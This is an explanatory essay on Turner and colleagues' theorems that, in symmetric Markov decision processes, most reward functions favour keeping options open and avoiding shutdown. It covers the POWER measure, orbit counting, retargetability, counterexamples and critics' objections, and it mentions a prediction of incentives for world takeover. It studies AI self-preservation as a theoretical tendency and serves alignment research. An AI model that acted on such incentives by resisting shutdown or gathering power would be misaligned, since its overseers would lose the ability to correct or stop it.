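# Symmetry and retargetability arguments that most goals favour power-seeking

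## What question do these arguments answer?

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AI agents with very different goals would tend to stay in operation and keep their options open. An agent built to prove theorems and an agent built to run a warehouse would both do worse at their tasks if someone switched them off, and both could usually do better with more computers, money or time. If the thesis is right, a designer cannot count on a harmless-looking goal to produce an agent that lets people switch it off.

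The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, held in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, if an agent's goal lies some way in the future, then in many scenarios it can help achieve the goal if it still exists, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns for instrumental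 reasons, but we don't say they have a drive to do so.

Critics doubted that machines would seek power. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. This doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, which doesn't assume such an instinct. But his "wide range" of goals is vague, and a sceptic can fairly ask how wide it is and how to count goals.

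Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set out with several co-authors to replace the phrase with a theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the central paper, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), went through several versions before reaching its final form in 2021. It addresses a narrower question than Bostrom's. In a fixed environment, for what share of goals is it best for the agent to keep its options open, and which features of the environment determine that share?

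### The formal setting

Turner and his co-authors work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning where agents learn from numerical rewards. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. When the agent acts, the current state and the action alone determine the probability of each possible next state.

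A robot with five states will do as an example:

```
Start ---> Off        (stays there)
  |
  +------> Corridor ---> Library    (stays there)
              |
              +--------> Workshop   (stays there)
```

From Start, the robot can go to Off, where someone has shut it down, or to the Corridor. From the Corridor, it has to go on to the Library or the Workshop. Off, Library and Workshop are terminal states, which the robot never leaves once it has entered them. Off is mathematically the same kind of state as the other two, and "shutdown" is only a label for it.

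In this model, the agent's goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent collects that number at every step it spends in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t* before it is added to the total. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects a higher discounted total from any state. The total an optimal policy collects from state *s* under reward function *R* is the optimal value, V\*_R(s, γ).

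Suppose the rewards are 0.7 for Off, 0.2 for the Corridor, 0.9 for the Library and 0.4 for the Workshop. The robot can get 0.7 at every step from now on, or 0.2 for one step and then 0.9 at every step after that. At γ = 0.5 the optimal policy goes to Off. At γ = 0.9 it goes through the Corridor to the Library. The two routes tie at γ = 5/7, or about 0.71. So whether shutdown is optimal for a given goal can depend on how heavily the agent discounts future reward, which is why many of the results about shutdown concern agents whose discount rate γ is at or near 1.

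### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power in the everyday sense of an ability to achieve goals in general. Money is power because it helps with many goals, and a deactivated agent has none because it can no longer influence anything. To attach a number to a state, they ask how well an agent that starts there could do on average over many possible goals. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

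$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula takes the best total the agent could collect from *s* and subtracts the reward of *s* itself, which the agent receives whatever it does. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of future reward under the best policy, and the expectation 𝔼 averages that over the goals in D. The values at γ = 0 and γ = 1 are defined by taking a limit.

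Now suppose that under D each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From Off the robot can only stay in Off, so its POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. From the Corridor it can go to whichever of the Library and the Workshop has the higher reward. The chance that both draws fall below *x* is x², so the larger one has density 2x, and its mean is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Neither value depends on γ. The mean of the largest of *n* uniform draws is n/(n+1), so a far-sighted robot at Start, which can still reach three resting places, has POWER 3/4. At γ near 0 the same robot has POWER of only 2/3, because it cares only about the better of the two neighbouring states, Off and the Corridor.

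Turner and colleagues call one action more POWER-seeking than another when it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. For uniform rewards, going to the Corridor is more POWER-seeking than going to Off.

The measure assumes that the agent plays optimally for whatever goal it receives. The paper acknowledges the odd result that a person's POWER includes the ability to buy the winning lottery ticket, since some policy open to them does so, though nobody would call this a real ability. An appendix offers a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows how to find, rather than the optimal one. In that variant, an agent can gain POWER just by learning more about its surroundings.

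### The choice of distribution

The 1/2 and the 2/3 came from a particular D, and another D gives other numbers. Let D put all its weight on one reward function, with 1 for Off and 0 for every other state:

| State | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, reward only at Off |
|---|---|---|
| Start (γ near 1) | 3/4 | 1 |
| Off | 1/2 | 1 |
| Corridor | 2/3 | 0 |
| Library or Workshop | 1/2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the shutdown state has the maximum possible POWER for rewards between 0 and 1, and the Corridor has none. The arithmetic is correct, because if the goals in D reward only being off, then being off is the best position from which to achieve them.

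A 2020 revision of the paper contains a counterexample in which every state's reward is independent and identically distributed, so no state gets special treatment. From its starting state the agent can go up, to a state it never leaves, or right, through two intermediate states, to a choice between two final ones. Going right always leads to more POWER. At a discount rate of γ = 0.12, going up is optimal with probability 0.498 if rewards are uniformly distributed. If they are drawn from a distribution tilted towards high values, where the chance of a draw below *x* is x², the probability rises to 0.509. (Turner and colleagues print about 0.91 for the tilted case, which cannot be right. At so low a discount rate the agent is mostly comparing two neighbouring states whose rewards have the same distribution, so the probability must be close to one half.) The margin is tiny, but it refutes the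 general claim that the action with more POWER is always more likely to be optimal. Going up becomes more likely to be optimal because the return from going right is a weighted average of several draws, and a single draw from the tilted distribution exceeds its mean more than half the time.

A conclusion that rests on a single distribution over goals is open to the objection that real designers do not draw goals from that distribution. For example, nobody chooses a reward function by assigning a random reward to each state of the world.

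### From the first theorems to the 2021 paper

The earliest results, from 2019, assumed independent and identically distributed rewards, and Turner at first announced them without qualification as proof that optimal policies tend to seek power. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed that he had misread his last theorem. Under that theorem, if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it must be at least K times as likely to be optimal. But the contribution is already weighted by the probability of optimality, so one has to know that probability before one can use the theorem to bound it.

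Turner conceded the point in a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which calls the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no error in the proofs but thought he had misinterpreted one of them. The post also gives a counterexample, suggested by Shah, to the broad claim. A student can go to college and then pick one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more POWER because it keeps all three careers open. Yet if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the best career requires college two times out of three, so for most goals the student should go straight there.

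That example disproved the idea that optimal agents always head for the states with the most POWER, wherever they start. Turner kept a more modest claim: for agents that care enough about the distant future, most goals favour staying alive in Pac-Man and delaying the end of a game of tic-tac-toe. The 2020 revision proved theorems of this kind with explicit conditions on the environment, still assuming independent and identically distributed rewards.

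The 2021 version no longer assumes a particular distribution over rewards. Turner and colleagues take an arbitrary distribution, even one that rewards only Off, and consider it together with all its permuted versions, which assign the same rewards to different states (the set of these versions is its orbit). They prove that, in suitable environments, at least as many of these versions favour the option-rich choice as favour the alternative. The theorem allows for goals for which shutdown is best, so producing such a goal does not refute it. A critic can still object to the counting because a designer may be far more likely to pick some versions than others, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

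In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner goes beyond the theorems and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The 2021 paper cautions that its results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power, and notes that learned policies are rarely optimal.

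There are therefore two claims to examine. The first is about optimal agents. In environments with certain symmetries, most permuted versions of any reward function make it optimal to keep more options open, and for agents that maximise long-run average reward this usually means avoiding shutdown. The second, which Turner developed with his doctoral adviser Prasad Tadepalli and included in the dissertation, assumes only that the process choosing the behaviour is retargetable, not that it is optimal. A process is retargetable if changing its objective can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Turner holds that useful methods of training AI systems often have this property.

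## What does "most reward functions" mean, and why does the count come out that way?

There are infinitely many reward functions, and a share of an infinite collection depends on how one measures it. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting reward functions into finite families and counting within each one. The members of a family use the same numbers and differ only in which state gets which number.

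A fork in the game Pac-Man illustrates the method. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the game to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a nearby ghost kills him. If he goes right, he stays alive and can finish at a cherry or at an apple. The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and an optimal agent brings about the outcome with the highest number. This is equivalent to having a reward function when only the reward of the final state matters. The utility function doesn't depend on the game's usual score, so it can give any outcome the highest number, including death.

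### Six ways to hand out three numbers

Suppose the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. An agent with this goal goes left and dies. The same three numbers can go to the three outcomes in six ways:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | How to reach this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | starting point 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | swap ghost and cherry in 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | swap ghost and apple in 1 |
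| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | starting point 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | swap ghost and cherry in 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | swap ghost and apple in 2 |

The ghost is best in two rows and a fruit is best in four, so an optimal agent avoids the ghost under four of the six utility functions.

The count comes out this way because the 10 can go to any of three outcomes, and two of them are fruit. This reasoning is enough when there are only three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use a slower argument, which pairs functions off, because it still works when the table can't be written out.

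If a utility function makes the ghost strictly best, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's makes the cherry strictly best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple strictly best. Each ghost-favouring function therefore yields two fruit-favouring ones, and none of these is counted twice. Repeating a swap restores the original function, so one swap can't turn two different functions into the same one. The two swaps can't produce the same function either, because one puts the top number on the cherry and the other puts it on the apple. So there are at least twice as many fruit-favouring functions as ghost-favouring ones, whatever the three numbers are.

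The argument doesn't work in reverse. Swapping the rewards for ghost and cherry turns (5, 10, 0), listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, into (10, 5, 0), which favours the ghost. But the same swap turns (5, 0, 10) into (0, 5, 10), which still favours the apple. No relabelling could make all four fruit-favouring functions favour the ghost, because there are only two ghost-favouring functions.

### Orbits and the "most" relation

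A permutation is a relabelling that changes which outcome gets which number. The orbit of a utility function is the set of all functions that permutations can turn it into, including the function itself. The six rows above are the orbit of (10, 5, 0). Repeated numbers make an orbit smaller. For example, the orbit of (10, 0, 0) has three members, and the orbit of (5, 5, 5) has one. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit.

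For the five-state robot, assigning five different rewards to the states in every possible order produces an orbit of 120 reward functions. If the robot cares only about long-run average reward, its best choice depends on which of Off, Library and Workshop has the highest reward. That is Off in 40 members of the orbit and Library or Workshop in the other 80. These counts are the same even if the designer started from a reward function that favours Off, because every member of the orbit generates the same orbit.

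Let *A* and *B* be two sets of options, here *A* = {ghost} and *B* = {cherry, apple}. For an optimal agent, let *f*(*A* | *u*) be 1 if some outcome in *A* is optimal under the utility function *u*, and 0 otherwise. The general form of the "most" relation, in Turner and Tadepalli's version, requires the following of every *u* in the set of goals under consideration:

$$\big|\{u' \in \text{Orbit}(u) : f(B\mid u') > f(A\mid u')\}\big| \;\ge\; n\,\big|\{u' \in \text{Orbit}(u) : f(B\mid u') < f(A\mid u')\}\big|.$$

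In words, at least *n* times as many members of each orbit strictly favour *B* as strictly favour *A*. Turner and colleagues' original definition is the case *n* = 1.

With *n* = 1, the definition is weaker than the everyday word "most", because it requires only "at least as many", which an exact tie satisfies. If going right led only to the cherry, half the members of an orbit with distinct numbers would favour the ghost and half the cherry, so the relation would hold in both directions. Turner and colleagues therefore add a second part to their theorems, showing that the reverse relation fails when the larger set has a useful option left over after the swap has matched up the rest. In the Pac-Man case, the ghost does not have a "most" relation over the fruit, because only 2 members of the orbit favour the ghost and 4 favour the fruit.

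In another respect the definition is stronger than the everyday word, because it has to hold in every orbit. If the claim were only that more than half of all reward functions favour survival, there could still be a special family where the opposite was true, and a careful designer might hope to work within it. The definition rules out such families. A designer can still pick (10, 5, 0) and get an agent that walks into the ghost, but no choice of three numbers makes a majority of their possible assignments do so.

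### From one swap to many

One swap that reverses the preference guarantees that at least half of each orbit finds *B* at least as good as *A*. Turner and colleagues suspected that more symmetry should mean a stronger tendency, and asked in 2021 whether a million such swaps would guarantee more than one does. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do, under three conditions:

1. Each of the *n* permutations turns every member of the orbit that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
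2. The resulting functions are still in the set of goals under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never lead to the same function, even when they start from different members.

The count then works as in the Pac-Man argument. Let *a* be the number of members that favour *A*. Each of the *n* permutations sends them to *a* distinct members that favour *B*, and these *n* sets don't overlap. So at least *na* members favour *B*.

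If no member of the orbit is indifferent, *B* wins in at least *n*/(*n*+1) of it: half for one swap, two thirds for two, and all but one in 1,000,001 for a million. Ties need more care. Take the numbers 10, 10 and 0, whose orbit has three members:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | tie between ghost and fruit |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | tie between ghost and fruit |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | fruit strictly better |

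Turner and Tadepalli's bound is that *B* is at least as good as *A* in at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the orbit. Equivalently, at most one member in *n*+1 strictly favours *A*, with or without ties. In this orbit, *B* is at least as good in all three members, but only one strictly favours the fruit, so a two-thirds bound on strict preference would be false.

An optimal agent in Pac-Man automatically satisfies the condition that different permutations lead to different functions, but Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which the condition fails. The goals are the six arrangements of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, again in the order ghost, cherry, apple. An artificial decision rule picks the ghost for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and a fruit for the other three. Exchanging the ghost's number with either fruit's always turns a ghost choice into a fruit choice. The split is still three to three,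 rather than the two-thirds majority for fruit that two such swaps would give if the condition held, because the six swaps produce only three functions, each of them twice. For example, swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3).

When *A* has several outcomes, each swap has to exchange all of them at once. Suppose *A* has two outcomes and *B* has five. One swap can exchange the pair in *A* with two outcomes in *B*, and another can exchange it with a different two, leaving one over. So *n* = 2 and the guarantee is two thirds. If all seven utilities differ, the true share is 5/7, or about 71%, because five of the seven places where the highest utility can go are in *B*. The formula gives a lower bound, which can be slightly below the true share because *n* is rounded down to a whole number.

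### Distributions over goals

A probability distribution over reward functions can describe uncertainty about which goal an agent will have, and the method extends to such distributions. Permuting a distribution means drawing reward functions from it and relabelling the states the same way for every draw. The orbit of the distribution is the set of distributions that the different relabellings produce. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a bell-shaped distribution over the rewards of two states. Swapping the states gives its mirror image, and the two distributions make up the whole orbit.

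They compare the count to an election in which every distribution in the orbit votes for the fruit or the ghost, whichever is more likely to be optimal under that distribution. An individual reward function is the special case of a distribution with all its weight on that function.

For example, suppose there is a 52% chance that the goal gives 1 to the ghost and 0 to both fruits, and a 48% chance that it gives 1 to the cherry and 0 to the other two outcomes. Relabelling produces six distributions:

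| Chance ghost is best | Chance cherry is best | Chance apple is best | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 0% | Ghost |
| 52% | 0% | 48% | Ghost |
| 48% | 52% | 0% | Fruit |
| 48% | 0% | 52% | Fruit |
| 0% | 52% | 48% | Fruit |
| 0% | 48% | 52% | Fruit |

The fruit wins by four votes to two again. To see why it has to, write p_D(*X*) for the probability that some outcome in *X* is optimal when the goal comes from *D*. Suppose *D* votes for the ghost, and let *D′* be the version of *D* with ghost and cherry exchanged. The cherry's chance under *D′* is the ghost's chance under *D*, and the ghost's chance under *D′* is the cherry's under *D*. Therefore

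$$p_{D'}(\text{fruit}) \ge p_{D'}(\text{cherry}) = p_D(\text{ghost}) > p_D(\text{fruit}) \ge p_D(\text{cherry}) = p_{D'}(\text{ghost}),$$

and *D′* votes for the fruit. The same chain works for the apple.

The two swaps must also produce different distributions. The argument about where the top number ends up no longer works here, so Turner and Tadepalli prove this by contradiction. Suppose *D*₁ and *D*₂ both favour the ghost, and that swapping ghost and cherry in *D*₁ gives the same distribution *E* as swapping ghost and apple in *D*₂. Under *D*₁ the ghost is more likely to be best than the apple. The swap gives the cherry the ghost's chance of being best and leaves the apple's unchanged, so in *E* the cherry is more likely to be best than the apple. Starting from *D*₂, the same steps show that in *E* the apple is more likely to be best than the cherry, which is a contradiction.

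Each vote depends only on which probability is larger, not on the margin. In the example, two of the four votes for the fruit come from distributions that favour it by 52% to 48%, and a distribution that gave a fruit a 99.9% chance would also count as one vote. An outcome can also win the vote and still be unlikely. Suppose the game had 100 possible final states instead of three, with rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The chance that a given ghost state is optimal is 1%, and the chance that the cherry or the apple is optimal is 2%. The relation between fruit and ghost still holds with *n* = 2, yet an optimal agent will end up somewhere else 97% of the time. For the result to apply to survival, *B* has to contain every outcome that requires staying alive.

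### Chaining comparisons

Even if most goals favour *Y* over *X*, and most favour *Z* over *Y*, it doesn't follow that most favour *Z* over *X*. Turner and colleagues warn that their inequalities hold for pairs of states, and that the goals that support one inequality may not be the ones that support the next.

The conclusion can even be the reverse of the truth. Imagine three routes that each end in one of the three outcomes at random:

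| Route | Ends at ghost | Ends at cherry | Ends at apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Y | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Z | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |

One orbit consists of the three goals that give 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the other two. An agent that wants only the ghost does best with X, then Y, then Z. If it wants only the cherry, the order is Y, Z, X, and if it wants only the apple, the order is Z, X, Y. So within this orbit, X beats Y for two of the three goals, Y beats Z for two, and Z beats X for two. Majority preferences among three election candidates can form a cycle for the same reason.

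Turner and Tadepalli prove that comparisons can be chained when only one of them holds for most goals and the others hold for every goal. If most goals favour *B* over *A*, and *C* is at least as good as *B* under every goal, then most goals favour *C* over *A*.

### When the count gives a probability

Four out of six is a count of functions. To get a probability from it, we need to know how likely each of the six is. If they are equally likely, the ghost is optimal with probability 1/3. If (10, 5, 0) has probability 95% and each of the others has 1%, the ghost is optimal with probability 96%. The "most" relation is true in both cases.

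In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) apply the theory to trained agents. They restate the definitions of the orbit and the *n*-fold relation, neither of which mentions how likely a goal is. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, they also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from those that fit the training data. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax. The counting argument cannot show whether this assumption is reasonable, because that depends on how real training works.

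In one special case, though, the relation does yield a statement about probability without any further assumption about weights. Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the POWER calculations for the robot. Exchanging two states then leaves the joint distribution of rewards unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. Since *B* must be at least as likely as *A* to be optimal for at least half of the orbit, the inequality holds for that one member, which is the distribution itself. The rewards don't have to be independent, as long as exchanging states leaves the distribution unchanged. For example, picking one state at random and giving it reward 1 also produces a one-member orbit, although the rewards depend on one another.

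This shortcut shows only that a fruit is at least as likely to be optimal as the ghost. Adding more swaps doesn't strengthen the result, because an orbit with one member can't produce a larger majority. The two-thirds figure comes from considering individual reward functions. When the distribution treats all states alike, every arrangement of a given set of reward values is equally likely. With *n* swaps, at most one arrangement in *n*+1 strictly favours *A*, so the probability that a randomly drawn reward function does so is at most 1/(*n*+1). With two swaps, the ghost is strictly best at most a third of the time.

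One-member orbits can also show that a "most" relation is false. A "most" relation must hold for every distribution that treats states alike, so one such distribution that violates it is enough to disprove it. Turner and colleagues use this on an environment with the same structure as Shah's example of college and trade school. For agents that care only about the long run, trade school gives at least as much POWER as college under every distribution, because it keeps every career open. But with independent uniform rewards, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three. Trade school therefore has a "most" relation over college for POWER but not for optimality.

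## Which environments and reward functions do the results cover?

In the Pac-Man example, swapping the rewards for the ghost and the cherry reversed the agent's choice because the agent could bring about either outcome for certain. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for any finite MDP that allows this kind of swap, so how widely the results apply depends on how many environments allow one.

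### What counts as a copy

For an agent that maximises long-run average reward, a policy's value depends only on the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. These shares form a list of numbers that add up to 1. Staying in Off gives a list with 1 for Off and 0 for every other state. Walking back and forth between two rooms gives 1/2 for each room.

An option set *B* contains a copy of an option set *A* when swapping some pairs of states turns every list in *A* into a list in *B*, with the numbers matching exactly. The main theorem about long-run reward also requires that the agent's remaining options, ignoring any that no goal makes uniquely best, don't involve any state that appears in *A* or *B*. If both conditions hold, most reward functions favour *B* over *A*.

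A corollary has a simpler condition. Suppose there are at least two states that the agent can reach with certainty and then stay in forever. Then, for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. If there are three or more such states, it is not also true that most reward functions favour ending up in that one. An agent that enters Off stays there, so the corollary applies to Off and implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

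Another theorem covers every discount rate, but it requires the paths after the two actions to match step by step, including any delays. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries it needs "hard-to-satisfy".

### Chance in the environment

Suppose the robot's building is unreliable. From the Corridor the robot can head for the Library or the Workshop, but half the time it gets stuck in the Hall on the way and stays there. Shutdown still works every time. The robot's options are now:

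| Option | Off | Library | Workshop | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head for the Library | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Head for the Workshop | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Swapping states cannot turn a 1 into two halves, so the Corridor options contain no copy of shutdown and the theorem doesn't apply. The tendency itself also fails here. The rewards 10, 9, 7 and 0 can be assigned to the four resting places in 24 ways, and the Corridor is worth the average of the Hall's reward and the better of the two rooms' rewards. Shutdown beats that average in all 12 arrangements where Off has 10 or 9, in the two where Off has 7 and the Hall has 0, and in none where Off has 0. Shutdown is therefore optimal in 14 arrangements and the Corridor in 10. But if the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the Corridor is optimal in three arrangements out of four. So neither choice has a "most" relation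 over the other, even though the Corridor leads to three resting places and offers a choice between two rooms.

The results can still apply when outcomes are random, provided the randomness follows a regular pattern. For example, shutting down might leave the robot in one of two off-states with probability 1/2 each, while each Corridor route led to its own pair of rooms with the same probabilities. Exchanging the pairs would then produce an exact copy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity", meaning randomness without such a pattern, can make their condition hard to satisfy.

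In online discussions of the paper, one critic argued that this understates the problem and that the theorems almost never apply when the environment is random. If one action causes death with probability 0.7515746, and no consequence of the other action has that probability, no exchange of outcomes will work. The critic also considered a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost always moves at random. A final state records where the ghosts are, so a living Pac-Man can't reach any particular final state for certain, and even the simple corollary doesn't apply. The corollary does apply to the original game near a deadly ghost, because ghosts in that game move at random only while they can't kill Pac-Man.

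Turner replied that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. His sketch starts from rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and holds that the probability of an action being optimal should change only a little when the environment changes a little. The robot bears this out. Let ε be the chance of getting stuck in the Hall. Off is best with probability

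$$1-\left[(1-\varepsilon)\tfrac{2}{3}+\varepsilon\,\tfrac{1}{2}\right]=\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{6}.$$

That is 33.3% with no risk, 33.5% at a 1% risk and 41.7% at a 50% risk, so most goals drawn this way still favour the Corridor.

The claim about every orbit is more fragile. With the risk still at 1% and rewards of 100, 99.5, 0 and −10,000, shutdown is again optimal in 14 of the 24 arrangements. When the Hall has −10,000, for example, the 1% risk lowers the Corridor's value by 100 points, which is enough to make shutdown best even if it is worth 0. A theorem about approximate symmetry therefore can't guarantee a majority in every orbit, however small the irregularity. Turner's sketch concludes only that most orbits would still have one, and he didn't prove this. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

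### Loops and reversible moves

The same critic objected that the theorems may fail when the agent can go round in loops. Loops alone don't break the theorems, since the main example in Turner and colleagues' paper has a two-state loop on each side of its fork. But if the option-poor action leads to a three-state loop and the other action leads to no loop of that length, the larger set of options contains no copy of the smaller one, and the theorems don't apply.

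Unmatched loops can destroy the tendency for the same reason that chance can. Over the long run, a robot that walks back and forth between the Hall and the Library spends half its time in each, which gives them the same weights as a coin toss would. Suppose the building is reliable again, but a robot that avoids shutdown has to patrol for ever between the Hall and one of the two rooms. The options are then the same as in the table, and the count is again 14 to 10 in favour of shutdown.

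The tendency can hold even when the larger set of options contains no exact copy of the smaller one. Suppose one action leads to a two-room loop and the other to a choice of three resting places. The loop splits its time equally between its two rooms, which no resting place can match. Suppose we swap the rewards of the loop's two rooms with those of two resting places. If the loop was strictly best, its average reward exceeded the reward of every resting place. After the swap, some resting place has the larger of the loop's old rewards, which is at least the loop's old average, while the loop's new average is no higher than the best resting place's old reward. This one swap therefore reverses every strict preference for the loop. The general counting argument of Turner and Tadepalli needs only such a swap, so it covers cases that the exact-copy condition excludes.

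Reversible moves can remove the tendency to seek power. If the robot can step into the Corridor and come straight back, both choices leave it with the same long-run options, so an agent that cares only about long-run reward is indifferent between them.

The critic's sharper example was a car on a one-way street with five parking places, the last representing shutdown. At each place the car can stay or drive on, but it can't go back. At the first place, staying keeps all five places available and driving on gives one up, so staying has more POWER. But if the five rewards are all different, the best place is further on in 96 of the 120 arrangements, so driving on is optimal for most goals.

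Turner answered that the theorem predicts where the car ends up, and the car does stop before the last place in 96 of the 120 arrangements. The theorem also predicts that the car leaves the first place, since it can end up in four others. Turner and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, most goals favour the action with more POWER. The car falls outside this second result, which requires that the places reachable after each choice don't overlap, and a car that waits can still reach every place it could reach by driving on. Turner agreed that the paper needed a clearer account of when the theorems apply, and gave one. For agents that maximise average reward, if the loops and resting places reachable after action 2 contain a copy of those reachable after action 1, and the two sets don't overlap, then most goals favour action 2, and action 2 also tends to give more POWER. Shutdown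 always meets the no-overlap requirement, because an agent that is off can't do anything else. The critic was right that the theorem shows no tendency for or against a reversible move, but reversible moves elsewhere in the environment don't affect the result about avoiding Off.

Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The critic replied that swapping "intact" and "broken" in the description of every state pairs each goal that favours an intact vase with one that favours a broken vase. For agents that care only about the long run, both sides are partly right. Under half the arrangements of rewards, some state with an intact vase is best, and these agents strictly prefer not to break it. Under the other half, they will break the vase at some point but lose nothing by waiting, so no goal strictly favours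 breaking it now. Agents that discount the future do lose by waiting. In the smallest model, with one intact state and one broken state after the first step, their goals split evenly between breaking the vase immediately and leaving it intact.

Not every environment has the required structure, but Turner and colleagues argue that many of those used in reinforcement learning do, because they are built from repeated parts. For example, a robot that can reach three similar rooms has three matching sets of long-run options, one for each room.

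### First actions and final results

So far the numbers have belonged to states. Assigning them to something else can reverse the result, even in the same environment.

Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts on a platform and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every first action except down leads to death. If the agent's goal assigns a number to each first action and the agent takes the one with the highest number, that action can be any of the five. Only down keeps the agent alive, so most goals of this kind lead to death, by four to one.

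Suppose the goal assigns a number to each screen the game could end on. If death leads to one game-over screen and survival can lead to 999 others, only one in 1,000 arrangements of those numbers makes death best. In the rest, the agent goes down the ladder because that is the only way to reach the other screens.

Both counts are correct, but one concerns redirecting the agent from one keypress to another, and the other concerns redirecting it from one result to another. Turner and Tadepalli consider the keypress kind less worrying and less useful in practice.

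They use the second kind to study whether an optimal agent leaves the first room of the temple. Each goal assigns a number to every possible screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the room, because the rooms, the score and the items it carries can all vary. The advantage of leaving is at least as large as the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

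The result therefore depends on how finely the agent distinguishes outcomes. If Pac-Man is described with only two outcomes, "caught by a ghost" and "lived happily ever after", goals split evenly between them, but if the description distinguishes a vast number of game-over screens, most goals favour death. In online discussions, Turner argued that the modeller isn't free to choose the description, because the agent's architecture determines which situations it can tell apart, and that is an empirical matter. This answers the objection for a known agent, but it also means that the environment alone doesn't determine how strong the tendency is.

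### Goals built from features

Turner also criticised his own setting because designers reward things they can measure, such as points or touchdowns, and most permutations of such a goal are too complicated for anyone to specify. The second of Turner and Tadepalli's three conditions addresses this by requiring the permuted goals to belong to the set under consideration. If that set contains only goals built from features, the permutations have to swap features.

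Making the reward depend only on certain features of a place can strengthen or weaken the tendency to stay on. Suppose the robot can be off in two places (the dock and the yard) and on in three (two libraries and a workshop). If each place has its own reward and all five differ, staying on is best in 3/5 of the possible arrangements of those rewards. The theorem guarantees only half, because the three on-places have room for only one copy of the two off-places. If the reward instead depends only on whether a place is off, has books or has tools, there are three rewards to arrange, and two of them go to places where the robot is on, so staying on is best in 2/3 of the arrangements. If the reward depends only on whether the robot is on or off, staying on is best in half of the arrangements, however many rooms there are.

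Features that measure amounts work differently. Suppose the robot's reward is *b* for each book and *t* for each tool in the place where it ends up. Off has neither, the Library has one book, the Workshop has one tool and the Storeroom has one of each.

| Weights (*b*, *t*) | Swapped weights | Best place, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | Storeroom, Storeroom |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | Library, Workshop |
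| (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) | Off, Off |

The robot always stays on under the first two pairs of weights and always shuts down under the last. Off is worth 0 whatever the weights are, and swapping the last pair still leaves the robot choosing it. Every goal in that orbit therefore favours shutdown, so the "most" relation fails.

Adding an empty Hall where the robot can also stay on restores it. Negative weights then make Off and the Hall equally good, so no goal strictly favours shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli analyse rewards for the items an agent holds at the end of Montezuma's Revenge. Because negative weights can make it best to finish empty-handed, they consider only positive weights in part of that analysis.

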